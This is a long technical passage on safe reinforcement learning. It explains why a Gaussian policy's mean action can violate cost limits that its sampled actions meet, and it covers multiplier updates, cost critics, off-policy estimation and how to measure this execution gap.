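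A floor on the multiplier can have little effect because the penalty is the multiplier times the sampled violation. If every sampled episode ends in the band, the violation is zero, and so is the penalty at any multiplier. A floor matters when an occasional sampled episode fails, because the penalty for that failure is already substantial. It cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when the policy takes its mean actions.

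### Keeping the multiplier above zero

Rownak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their floor need not reduce performance. Suppose no policy can improve the objective by more than λ* per unit of expected violation. If the multiplier exceeds λ*, the penalty for any expected violation outweighs the improvement it allows, so the best penalised policy has an expected violation of zero and also solves the original problem. However, λ* is usually unknown. The result also covers only violations by sampled actions, so the mean policy may still violate the cost limit.

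The argument also assumes that the expected violation must be exactly zero. An ordinary cost limit gives the policy a positive allowance, and a floor above the ideal multiplier prevents the policy from using all of it. For the delivery robot with two routes, the ideal multiplier was about 0.17. At a floor of 0.2, the fast route scores 7 and the slow route scores 8, so the robot always takes the slow one. Its reward falls from 7.43 to 4, and 20 of its 25 units of allowance go unused. A floor that protects against lost pressure can therefore add to the excess caution.

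Too strong a penalty can also harm learning. In their earlier study, Rownak and colleagues varied the strength of the terminal penalty, using a single random seed. The share of sampled episodes in the band was 39.8% at a setting of 100, 79.7% at 350, and 49.2% at 1,000. They attribute the drop at 1,000 to noisier gradients. The study's results also suggest that pressure is not always lost. The multiplier had no positive floor, but it decayed in only one of four runs. In the other three, some sampled episodes kept missing the band, and the multiplier stayed near its maximum.

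Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep some pressure on the policy without a fixed floor. Their multiplier responds to the average episode cost c plus a second average, m, which gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after subtracting the cost penalty. Apart from a lower bound of zero and an upper cap, it satisfies

λ = β(c + m − d)

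where d is the cost limit and β controls how strongly the multiplier responds. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the multiplier becomes positive when the cost exceeds half the limit. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, a cost of 20 gives a multiplier of 1.5, and the motor in case A, with a sampled cost of 15.9, would still face a multiplier of about 0.7. But if all sampled episodes cost nothing, as when every trip ends in the charge band, the multiplier is zero.

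Yu and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian on velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the Ant task, the share of training updates that exceeded the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7%, while the final reward was almost the same (3,200 against 3,206). Starting the penalty earlier explains only part of the improvement, because a version with a fixed threshold at half the limit still exceeded the limit on 24.8% of updates. These figures come from training logs, so they show better control of the sampled cost but don't establish the cost of the mean policy.

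### Updating the multiplier on mean-policy rollouts

A more direct remedy is to run the mean policy at regular intervals during training and update the multiplier with its cost instead of the sampled cost. The multiplier then responds to a failure of the mean policy whatever its cause, which is useful because a policy can behave differently in training and evaluation for several reasons. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of operations-research tasks, reports such differences for several algorithms. It attributes the differences in SAC-Lagrangian and a similar method to their reuse of old data, and the differences in a penalty method to penalties that adapt late or unstably.

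The closest published example may be the SAC version of the method by Yu and colleagues, which computes its multiplier from recent "rollout/evaluation episodes". They do not say whether the evaluation episodes use mean actions. This version had an average cost below the limit of 25 on all five velocity tasks, while standard SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on three. The two methods also use different multiplier formulas, so the results do not show whether the choice of episodes affected the cost.

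Running five mean-policy episodes after every tenth batch of twenty training episodes adds only 2.5% to the total simulation, but such a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 because the layouts differ, the average of five episodes has a standard error of about 13, or half the limit. Twenty episodes would halve the error and raise the extra simulation to 10%. On a physical system, each of these episodes also carries whatever risk the mean policy poses.

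A harder problem is that the policy update still uses sampled costs. In the running example, the mean policy's cost is zero at any speed up to 2 metres per second, so the multiplier falls to zero and the reward pushes the mean speed up to that threshold. At that speed, about 500 of the 1,000 sampled steps are unsafe. Slightly above it, the mean policy's cost jumps to 1,000 and the multiplier rises sharply. OmniSafe reports large swings in PPO-Lagrangian's cost during training, and this jump could make them worse.

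Updating the multiplier with the larger of the sampled and mean-policy costs would avoid this, because the multiplier would rise even if only the mean policy exceeded the limit. The mean speed would still stay 1.96σ below the threshold, which is more cautious than necessary but may be acceptable where violations are serious.

In case A, even a correct multiplier has little effect, because moving the mean command to the edge of the dangerous band lowers the sampled cost by only about 0.3. If the move gives up 3 units of reward, the multiplier has to exceed about 10 before the move improves the penalised objective. That large multiplier then applies in every other state, where it may make the policy far too cautious. If the mean is exactly in the centre of the band, the sampled cost has no slope, and the policy gradient gives no direction in which to move. To correct such a policy efficiently,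 the update needs an estimate of the cost of the mean action. A cost critic could provide one, but only if it is accurate at the mean action, which may be rare in the training data.

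## Action coverage and the reliability of learned cost estimates

An engineer can evaluate a trained cost critic without running a new episode, but the critics in common safe reinforcement-learning methods estimate the cost of a policy that keeps sampling its actions. Even a critic without any error can therefore give the wrong cost for the mean policy. Real critics also have errors, and their size depends on how many training actions lie near the action being evaluated.

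### Three meanings of a cost estimate

A critic could estimate any of these quantities in state s:

- V(s), the expected future cost when the policy samples every action
- Q(s, μ(s)), the expected future cost when the policy takes the mean action once and samples from then on
- V_mean(s), the expected future cost when the policy takes the mean action at every step

The mean-policy cost is the average of V_mean over the starting states.

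PPO-Lagrangian's critic learns V(s), which takes only the state as input, so an engineer cannot evaluate it at the mean action. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the critic's loss for a PID version used to collect data. That loss fits the critic's output for each state to the discounted costs that followed that state in sampled episodes.

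SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic Q takes a state s and an action a. For every stored step, training moves Q(s, a) towards c + γQ(s′, a′), where c is the recorded cost, s′ is the next state and a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy. In the trained critic, Q(s, μ(s)) therefore estimates the discounted cost of taking the mean action μ(s) once and sampling every later action from the policy.

For three earlier examples, critics with no error would return these undiscounted costs:

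| Situation | V(s) | Q(s, μ(s)) | V_mean(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor in the narrow band (case A), 100 steps left | 15.9 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Robot in the rut, 500 steps left | 10 | 11 | 500 |
| Vehicle at the centre of its lane, 1,000 steps left | 29 | 29 | 0 |

In the first two rows, Q(s, μ(s)) is slightly above V(s), which gives the correct direction of the gap but not its size. In the third row the two are nearly equal, although the mean policy never enters the hazard. Discounting shrinks the differences but does not remove them. With γ = 0.99, the figures for the rut are 9.2, 10.1 and 99. The performance-difference identity can recover V_mean from Q and V, but only by using the states that the mean policy visits.

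To learn V_mean directly, the engineer can replace the sampled a′ in the critic's target with μ(s′), a method known as fitted Q evaluation. Methods with a deterministic actor do this during training. For example, *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a deterministic policy with a Lagrangian multiplier and uses that policy's own next action in the cost critic's target, so the critic estimates the cost of deterministic actions throughout training.

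The new target requires an accurate estimate of Q(s′, μ(s′)), but a Gaussian policy's data contain only sampled actions. Any error in this estimate enters the targets for the states that precede s′.

### How few samples lie near the mean

A Gaussian has its highest density at the mean, but the volume close to any point is small when the action has many components. The share of samples within a given distance of the mean therefore falls quickly as components are added. The table assumes equal, independent noise in each component and a batch of 20,000 steps:

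| Action components | Typical distance from the mean | Share of samples within σ | Samples in the batch within σ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ | 68% | 7,700 |
| 2 | 1.4σ | 39% | 2,350 |
| 6 | 2.4σ | 1.4% | 6 |
| 8 | 2.8σ | 0.18% | 0.2 |

These samples also come from different states, so in any one region of the state space, a robot with eight action components may never have taken an action near the policy's mean.

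A lack of nearby samples does little harm if the cost is smooth and the critic can represent its shape. In the earlier example of six motors with σ = 0.3, noise adds 0.54 to the energy cost per step. If every mean action is zero, the average cost is therefore 0.54 for the sampled actions and zero for the mean action. A quadratic function of six variables has 28 coefficients, so a quadratic model fitted to a few hundred samples with noise-free costs would return zero at the mean, even if none of the samples were close to it. The samples lie on all sides of the mean, and the model interpolates between them.

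A linear model fitted to the same data would predict a cost of about 0.54 at the mean action, because the samples are spread evenly around that action and the best-fitting plane passes through their average. It would therefore predict an execution gap of zero. A neural network can represent curvature, but it may not have learned the right amount. If it has learned mostly the slope of the cost, its estimate at the mean action will be too close to the average cost of the samples.

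Interpolation fails when a hazard is narrower than the spacing between samples. In case A with one action component, 16% of the sampled actions fall in the dangerous band, or about 3,200 violations in 20,000 steps. That is enough data for a critic that can resolve the band, but a critic that smooths the cost over a distance of one σ returns about 0.23 at the mean, where the true cost per step is 1.

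If a violation requires all six action components to be within 0.1 of their means, a random draw causes one with a probability of 0.0016%, and the batch has a 73% chance of containing none. A critic could fit every sample in a batch without violations perfectly and still estimate zero cost for the mean action, which always causes a violation. More training on the same batch would not correct that estimate.

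Case B is easier for the critic to learn because a wide hazard with one edge leaves many samples on both sides of that edge. The critic may blur the edge, but the data at least show that a hazard exists.

### Shrinking noise and old replay data

When the noise is very small, all the sampled actions are close to the mean, so the critic's estimates can be accurate at the mean action but very unreliable a short distance away.

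Suppose the future cost varies with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to the current action, and the critic fits a straight line to 1,000 samples of a single action component. If σ is the standard deviation of the action noise, the estimated difference in cost between the mean action and an action 0.1 away has a standard error of 0.06 at σ = 0.5, 0.3 at σ = 0.1, and 3.2 at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.01, a hazard 0.1 away is ten standard deviations from the mean, so the batch will contain no sample from it.

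This matters little once training has finished, because the gap is then usually small, but it does matter if training continues. The next update may move the mean towards an action with a low estimated cost, and that estimate relies on the network extrapolating beyond the actions in the data. It also matters if the deployed system executes its commands imprecisely.

Off-policy methods such as SAC-Lagrangian keep old steps in a replay buffer, which can broaden action coverage. Earlier policies often had more noise, so the buffer can give the critic training data on actions away from the current mean. The recorded immediate costs and next states stay valid as long as the environment doesn't change.

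However, old data cover the actions that earlier policies took. If those actions had a mean of 0 and σ = 0.2, a current mean action of 1 is five standard deviations away, and a million stored actions would include on average only 0.3 that are 1 or higher. The critic therefore has to extrapolate its value for the current mean action. Its target for each old step uses an action from the current policy, so extrapolated values also enter the estimates for old states and actions.

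### The Constrained Decision Transformer ablation

Extrapolation is hardest to correct in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm cannot test an action whose cost is uncertain. Liu and colleagues compare random and deterministic actions in their paper on the Constrained Decision Transformer, an offline method. This sequence model takes a target reward, a target cost and the recent states and actions as inputs. It learns to imitate the actions in the dataset, and its output layer gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the next action.

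Liu and colleagues also trained a version with a deterministic head. They tested both on five simulated driving, flying and walking tasks, with three random seeds and 20 episodes each. In the table, cost is a multiple of the limit, so values above 1 are unsafe, and a reward of 100 equals the best episode in the dataset:

| Task | Cost, Gaussian head | Cost, deterministic head | Reward, Gaussian head | Reward, deterministic head |
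|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 1.42 | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 1.43 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 17.53 | 99.0 | 101.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 1.00 | 73.0 | 76.4 |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 1.36 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| Average | 0.72 | 4.55 | 83.0 | 86.0 |

The deterministic head has a higher cost in every task, but Car-Run accounts for most of the difference in the averages. Without Car-Run, the averages are 0.79 and 1.30. With the default limit of 10, a value of 17.53 corresponds to a cost of about 175 in a 200-step episode, which suggests that the car kept violating the constraint, for instance by staying above the speed threshold, rather than making occasional mistakes.

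Liu and colleagues conjecture that the policy wrongly rates an action missing from the dataset as both rewarding and safe. A deterministic policy then takes this action every time, while a random policy takes it only sometimes. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, and the third action is missing from the dataset. The trend in the data makes this action look best. A deterministic policy always takes it, so its expected cost is 10, while a policy that chooses actions in proportion to their reward takes it half the time and has an expected cost of 5.

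The argument depends on the policy preferring the wrongly rated action. If the policy gives a safe action a probability of 1/2 and the unsafe one a probability of 1/3, the deterministic policy has no cost and the random policy has an expected cost of 3.3. An error in the estimate can therefore produce a gap in either direction. A positive gap seems more likely when training searches for actions with a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost, since this favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

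The ablation also does not measure the execution gap, because Liu and colleagues trained the deterministic head separately, so its weights differ from those of the Gaussian model, and they do not report the cost of the Gaussian head's own mean. The deterministic version matched or exceeded the Gaussian version's reward in every task, so it may have followed the reward target more aggressively, which would raise the cost even without errors about unseen actions.

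The conjecture also fits the Constrained Decision Transformer less well than it fits methods that select actions by their estimated cost, because this model imitates a dataset and has no cost critic. Averaging is another possible cause in such a model. A deterministic head trained on squared error can output an unsafe action between two safe ones, as with the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations.

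Two later offline methods target errors in the cost estimates. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost estimates of unsafe actions and of actions outside the dataset, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds a safety margin where several critics disagree. Both papers treat underestimated cost as a real problem in offline data, which supports part of the conjecture. Neither shows that sampling from a policy is safer than taking its mean action.

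### Scoring the mean policy from sampled logs

Estimating one policy's cost from data that another policy collected is known as off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling is a standard way to do it without a critic. For a single decision, it multiplies every logged cost by the ratio

π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s)

and averages the results. If the new policy has half the noise of the logged one, actions near the mean count for more and distant ones for less.

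Reweighting the logged costs fails for the mean policy because the logged Gaussian samples never include its exact action, so all the weights are zero. Averaging the weighted costs would give an estimated cost of zero for any mean policy, however dangerous.

Clipping creates an exception when μ is at a bound. Half of the executed actions then equal the mean action, and importance sampling can use them with a weight of 2. If the action has several components, this works only when every component of μ is at a bound.

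Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, solved the problem for single decisions such as choosing a drug dose. Their estimator also counts logged actions close to the target action, and gives closer ones more weight:

estimated cost = average of K((μ(s) − a)/h) × c / (h π_log(a | s))

K is a kernel, a bump-shaped function that integrates to one, and the bandwidth h sets how close an action must be to the mean to count. For smooth costs, the bias grows with h² and with the cost's curvature around the mean, while the variance is proportional to 1/(nh) for n samples. A smaller bandwidth therefore reduces bias but increases variance because it uses fewer samples.

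With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate equals, on average, the cost of a Gaussian policy with noise level h instead of σ, so kernel smoothing lowers the action noise without removing it. In case A, the estimate would match the earlier table of costs by noise level, and at h = 0.1 it would still be about a third too low. At h = σ, all the weights equal one and the estimate is the sampled cost.

The bounds of the action range can cause a further error. If the mean action is at a bound and the logging density extends smoothly up to it, half of the kernel lies where there can be no data, and the estimate is about half the true cost. Kallus and Zhou correct this by rescaling the part of the kernel inside the range.

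### Long episodes

Each decision in an episode needs a weight. The obvious extension is to multiply the weights of all the steps so far, so an episode contributes to the estimate of a late cost only if all its earlier actions were close to the mean. Kallus and Uehara (2020) show in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* that this quickly becomes impractical as episodes get longer. With one action component and H steps, the mean squared error falls as n^(−4/(H+4)), where n is now the number of logged episodes. Halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes when H is 20, and 2²⁵¹ times as many when H is 1,000.

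Their better estimator avoids the product by reweighting states instead of whole histories. For each step, it estimates how much more often the mean policy reaches a state than the logged policy does, and applies the kernel only to the current action. The mean squared error then falls as n^(−4/5) for any episode length, so halving it takes about 2.4 times as many episodes. With ordinary importance sampling between two random policies, the error falls as n^(−1), so halving it takes twice as many. Episode length H still matters because the constant in front of the rate can grow with H⁴.

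The estimator is doubly robust. It starts from the critic's estimate for the mean policy and adds the critic's errors on logged steps, weighted by the state ratio and the kernel. The error in the result then depends largely on the product of the errors in the critic and in the weights, so the result can still be accurate when both are moderately inaccurate. If the logs come from an engineer's own training run, the engineer knows the action density, which removes one source of error.

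The theory requires the logged policy to sometimes reach every state that the mean policy reaches. A mean policy that stays in a loop for hundreds of steps may violate this condition. The theory also assumes that the probabilities of the next state and of the reward change smoothly with the action, which excludes simulators without randomness and yes/no costs that switch abruptly at a threshold. Kallus and Uehara tested only a simple linear system with 20 steps, and measured errors in the policy gradient, not in the estimated value.

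### Bandwidth to the power of the dimension

With d action components, the variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ), where n is the number of samples and h is the bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth therefore divides the usable data by about 64 with six components and by about 256 with eight.

One can express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. For a Gaussian policy and a Gaussian kernel with the same centre, it is n times (h√(2σ² − h²)/σ²)ᵈ. A single decision with 20,000 samples gives the following effective sizes:

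| Action components | h = 0.5σ | h = 0.2σ | h = 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,200 | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 8,750 | 1,570 | 400 |
| 6 | 1,670 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 730 | 0.8 | 0.003 |

At a bandwidth of h = 0.5σ, the data remain usable even with eight components, which may be enough for a smooth cost. The hazard in case A has a half-width of only 0.2σ, so the bandwidth would have to be below 0.2σ, leaving fewer than ten effective samples with six components.

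*Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (Lee, Guntara and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by making the kernel wide in directions where the estimated Q barely changes and narrow in the others. The method can then use samples that differ from the mean action in unimportant directions. When it trains a critic, the kernel weights the logged next actions in the critic's targets by their closeness to the mean action, so training never has to evaluate the critic at an action missing from the data.

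They also bound the error that smoothing introduces into Q. To leading order, it is at most the product of γ/(1−γ), h²/2 and the largest average curvature of Q, measured with the kernel's shape taken into account. With γ = 0.99, h = 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the bound is about 0.5. It assumes that Q is smooth in the action and excludes error from finite data.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with fitted Q evaluation on simulated walking and running tasks. They estimated average reward per step, not safety cost, but the estimation problem is the same. The table gives the root-mean-square error over ten seeds, with fitted Q evaluation first and the kernel method second:

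| Task | Logs from noise around a weaker policy | Logs half from the target's own noisy version | Logs from a weaker policy's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.083 / 0.023 | 0.033 / 0.019 | 0.561 / 0.536 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.637 / 2.080 | 0.080 / 0.418 | 6.394 / 4.698 |
| Walker2d | 241 / 0.032 | 1.05 / 0.036 | 86.3 / 1.36 |

The middle column is closest to the execution gap, because half of each dataset comes from a stochastic expert policy and the task is to evaluate that expert's mean action. Fitted Q evaluation has much smaller errors there than on the other datasets, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The data in the last column resemble a replay buffer, and both methods have their largest errors there, except for fitted Q evaluation on Walker2d.

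An ordinary critic can therefore be accurate at the mean action on one task and useless on another. One would expect an error like the 241 on Walker2d if extrapolated values kept entering the critic's own targets. Lee and colleagues suggest that fitted Q evaluation does well on HalfCheetah because episodes there never end early, so Q may change slowly with the action. If so, such a critic is least reliable on tasks where a small change of action makes a robot fall, and these tasks often have a safety cost.

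No single bandwidth suits every cost. *Deep Jump Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Continuous Treatment Settings* (2020) gives a simulated example in which the outcome changes shape across the action range, and a kernel with one bandwidth has either a large error or a large variance. The paper's method instead divides the range into intervals. Some recent work on kernel estimators for single decisions still concerns random target policies. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), for example, leaves deterministic policies to future work.

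### Conservative and ensemble cost critics

A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* points out, so an error that raises all its estimates equally is harmless. But when a method compares a cost estimate with a fixed limit, an estimate that is too low can make the policy unsafe, and one that is too high makes it needlessly cautious.

Off-policy methods tend to underestimate cost, which makes actions look safer than they are. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that minimising a noisy estimate produces a consistent downward bias. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 20, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates then averages 16.9, about 3 below the true cost. The bias can also accumulate through the critic's targets.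 If every target adds a further underestimate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate ends up nearly 10 too low.

A Gaussian policy spreads its actions around the one with the lowest estimated cost, while its mean policy may take exactly that action in every state. The estimation error can therefore be larger at the mean action than on average over sampled actions. The difference depends on the width of the dip in the critic's estimate. A dip much narrower than the policy's standard deviation σ hardly affects the policy update, because the update averages over samples. If the dip is much wider than σ, it affects sampled and mean actions about equally.

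*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian, together with poor compliance with the cost limit. Its remedy is to train an ensemble of critics and use an upper confidence bound:

Q_upper = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

where k sets the degree of caution. If four critics return 18, 21, 24 and 29, their mean is 23, which is below a limit of 25, but with k = 1 the upper bound is 27.1. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the same idea offline, and acknowledges that it leaves fewer policies that count as safe.

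Taking the maximum of the ensemble is simpler and gives 29 in this example. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the maximum of four critics to decide whether an action is safe enough to execute, and describes this as a heuristic. In its tests, prediction error was largest on the HalfCheetah task, where the method also behaved more conservatively.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) instead uses truncated quantile critics, which predict several quantiles of the future cost and leave some of them out of the estimate. Li and Kooij report competitive safety on velocity, navigation and driving tasks. Their method also changes how the policy explores, so the overall result does not show how much the critics contributed.

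All these methods correct errors in the estimate of whatever quantity the critic learns. If that quantity is V(s), a more cautious estimate still describes the sampled policy's cost. For the robot in the rut, an upper bound might raise the estimate from 10 to 14, which is still far below 500. For the vehicle in its lane, it would raise an estimate that is already far too high.

Ensembles also miss hazards that are absent from the data. In the six-component version of case A, most batches have no violation, so four critics trained on such a batch could all return zero at the mean action. Their standard deviation, upper bound and maximum would then also be zero. Different starting weights can make the critics disagree where data are scarce, but this isn't guaranteed, especially at a point surrounded by samples.

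*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* raises the cost estimates for actions outside the data, but this has a similar weakness. The mean action is the densest point of the policy's distribution, so a test based on that density would classify it as the most typical action, and its estimate would not be raised. Penalizing unfamiliar states may be more useful, because the mean policy often reaches them.

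Collecting data with the mean policy addresses both problems. If 5% of a 20,000-step batch comes from episodes with mean actions, the critic has 1,000 samples at the mean, in states that the mean policy reaches. The rollouts that update the multiplier could supply these samples, so no extra rollouts would be needed. The critic's target would also have to use mean actions, and PPO-Lagrangian would need a separate critic for them, because a single estimate of V(s) would mix costs from two policies. The critic's output would still be an estimate, which the engineer can test against fresh rollouts.

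## How to find the gap and its cause

When a policy's deployed cost differs from the cost in its training log, the missing action noise is only one possible reason. To narrow down the cause, an engineer can first check how the two costs were calculated, then measure the gap on one frozen network, vary the noise, restart the simulator from stored states, and finally test the cost critic.

### Rule out accounting errors

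The quickest check is to run the final checkpoint with sampled actions in the evaluation code. Suppose the logged training cost is 24 and the mean policy has a cost of 31, an apparent gap of +7. If the sampled policy has a cost of 33 in the same evaluation code, the execution gap is −2, and the remaining +9 comes from differences between training and evaluation other than the use of mean actions.

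The logged cost is often an average that includes episodes from older policies. If it covers the last 100 episodes and each batch has 20, it includes five versions of the policy. If the average costs in successive batches are 65, 55, 45, 35 and 25, the logged cost is 45, but the latest version's cost is 25.

The logged actions may not come from the sampled policy. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm, OQ-SAC, draws an action from the policy and then shifts it slightly towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. It shifts actions only while collecting data, so its training log records the behaviour of neither the sampled policy nor the mean policy.

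Observation normalisers are easier to overlook. For many policies, the software subtracts a running mean from each sensor reading and divides the result by a running standard deviation before passing it to the network. If speed had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, a speed of 2 reaches the network as 0. With a fresh normaliser (mean 0, standard deviation 1), it reaches the network as 2, which in training meant a speed of 3. Gymnasium, a widely used environment library, updates these statistics by default but has a setting that freezes them for evaluation. The normaliser in Stable-Baselines3 has a similar setting and can save and load its statistics. If the statistics keep updating during a comparison, the second policy tested receives different inputs from the first for the same sensor readings.

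Episode length also affects total cost. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums cost only until completion when a run succeeds, but over the full horizon when it fails, and reports separate averages for safe, unsafe and all runs. A mean policy that finishes in 400 steps instead of 800 can halve its episode cost without being any safer per step, and a robot that falls early may have a low cost because it stopped moving. Recording each episode's length alongside its cost makes both cases visible.

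*Evaluation*, a guide to testing agents trained with curriculum learning, warns that parallel simulation can favour short episodes. Suppose half of all episodes last 100 steps and have a safety cost of zero, and the other half last 1,000 steps and have a safety cost of 50. If 100 simulators run at once and the engineer keeps the first 50 episodes to finish, all of them will almost certainly be short, and the measured average cost will be zero instead of 25. Stable-Baselines3 avoids this by assigning each simulator a fixed share of the episodes. The guide also notes that a curriculum changes the mix of training tasks, so the training results describe different tasks from the test.

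Discounting can hide late violations almost completely. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.7% of one at the start.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost makes the policy look safer than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true cost of 30, and each is measured over 100 episodes with a standard error of 5, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 21 on average. If the cost limit is 25, the chosen checkpoint will usually appear to meet it, although none of the checkpoints does. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes this bias.

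### Measure the gap on one frozen network

Once training and evaluation count cost the same way, the engineer freezes the weights and the normaliser and runs the checkpoint with randomly sampled actions and again with mean actions, keeping the cost function, episode limit and starting states the same. The gap is the difference between the two average costs, and it needs a confidence interval.

If episode costs have standard deviation s in both arms, and the arms are independent, a 95% interval of ±w on the difference requires

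n = 2 × (1.96 s / w)²

episodes per arm. With s = 50 and w = 10, n is about 192. The default in Stable-Baselines3 is ten episodes, which would give an interval of ±44, wider than a typical cost limit.

A standard deviation of 50 is realistic for navigation tasks. In OmniSafe's results, PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 41 with a spread of 61 on PointGoal2, and an average cost of 21 with a spread of 36 on PointButton1. These spreads may also include differences between training runs, so they are only a rough estimate of the variation between episodes.

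Pairing episodes by running both policies on the same hazard layout can reduce the number of episodes needed. A difficult layout tends to raise both costs, so much of that variation cancels in the difference. If the two costs have equal standard deviations and correlation ρ, the required number of pairs is 192 × (1 − ρ), which is 96 when ρ is 0.5 and about 19 when ρ is 0.9.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used 22 shared seeds in an economic simulator and measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95% interval of −0.097 to 0.018 for the effect of a basic income on wealth inequality. Pairing them narrowed the interval to −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero. But Sharma's seeds controlled whole training runs, so these correlations are weak evidence of how strongly two versions of one trained robot controller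 would correlate. A pilot of 20 or 30 pairs would give a first estimate of that correlation.

Pairing does not help for the vehicle in its lane, because its mean-policy cost is zero in every episode and there is no shared variation to cancel. Pairing makes the interval wider if layouts that are hard for the sampled policy are easy for the mean policy, because the two policies' costs are then negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.3, the comparison would need 250 pairs.

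If the action noise and the environment share a random number generator, the sampled policy draws numbers that the mean policy doesn't, so later random events in the environment will differ between the two runs. Separate generators prevent this. Tetteh and Fleming reset evaluation episode i with seed 1000 + i, so anyone with their stored policies could run the sampled versions on the same layouts.

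Rare failures can make an interval far too narrow. In the earlier example, 5% of episodes start in a rut, where the mean policy incurs a cost of 500. A test of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of including none of these. Even 100 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, which would add 15 to the average cost if each failure costs 500.

An interval from −3 to +17 does not show that the gap is zero, and it describes only one network. To learn about the training method, the engineer has to repeat the comparison for several training seeds and treat each network's gap as one observation, because 300 episodes from three networks come from only three independent training runs.

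### Sweep the noise level

The next step is to multiply σ by a factor, the noise scale, and rerun the frozen policy at several values between 1 (the sampled policy) and 0 (the mean policy). In a squashed policy the factor applies before the tanh. Four earlier examples would give these expected costs:

| Example | Scale 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, mean inside a narrow hazard | 16 | 31 | 58 | 100 |
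| Case B, mean just outside a wide hazard | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot in a rut | 10 | 178 | 500 | 500 |
| Robot choosing between two routes | 25 | 27 | 32 | 40 |

The third row assumes the robot gets out whenever the noise pushes it forwards by more than 1.28 times the original σ, which happens with probability 0.1 per step at full noise.

If the cost falls as the noise shrinks, as in case B, the noise was causing the violations. The cost is still practically zero at a quarter of the original noise, so the deployed motor can tolerate command errors of about that size.

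A cost that rises steadily can mean that the mean action lies in a hazard, but the two-route robot produces a similar curve because it stays within the limit only when its actions are random. The costs of individual episodes distinguish the two causes. Each episode of the two-route robot has a cost of either 5 or 40 at any noise level, while in case A the episode costs cluster around their average.

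In the rut, the cost climbs steeply as the noise shrinks and then stays at its maximum, because noise below a certain size never frees the robot. If the cost instead jumps only between the smallest noise scale tested and zero, even a tiny disturbance prevents the failure, which suggests a loop in a noiseless simulator.

The sweep can also reveal problems that cancel out in the gap. The earlier episode, with 16 steps like case A and 84 like case B, has a cost of about 16 with full noise or none, but 7 at a noise scale of 0.5 and 9 at 0.25. This dip shows that the noise has two opposite effects. The policy would be safer with half its noise than with all or none of it. Theoretical work tends to compare only the two ends of the sweep. For instance, Montenegro and colleagues bound the difference between the noisy and noise-free versions of their training objective.

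If the action has several components, scaling the noise in one at a time shows which of them matters. Discrete choices need a separate test. The truck controller trained by Rownak and colleagues samples an engine switch as well as continuous actions. Running it with a sampled switch and mean continuous actions, and then the reverse, would separate the effects of the two kinds of randomness. They also evaluated the deterministic policy every 20 updates during training. Adding sampled episodes at the same checkpoints would show when a gap appeared.

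### Restart the simulator from stored states

The vehicle in its lane and the motor in case B both get safer as the noise shrinks, but for different reasons. A single noisy command pushes the motor over its threshold, while the vehicle reaches the edge of its lane through many small deviations. To separate the effect of the actions from that of the states they lead to, the engineer saves complete simulator states during sampled episodes and starts three kinds of run from each:

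- sample every action
- take the mean action once, then sample
- take the mean action until the episode ends

Averaged over many runs, these give V(s), Q(s, μ(s)) and V_mean(s), the three meanings of a cost estimate.

Subtracting the first average from the second gives the effect of taking the mean action once. Adding up the average of this effect over every step of the sampled episodes gives a one-step total. By the performance-difference identity, the same sum over the states the mean policy visits equals the execution gap. If the one-step total and the measured gap differ by more than their sampling error, the two policies visit different states, and that difference affects the cost.

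| Example | One-step total | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|
| Motor in the narrow band (case A), 100 steps | +84 | +84 |
| Robot in a rut, 500 steps | +10 | +490 |
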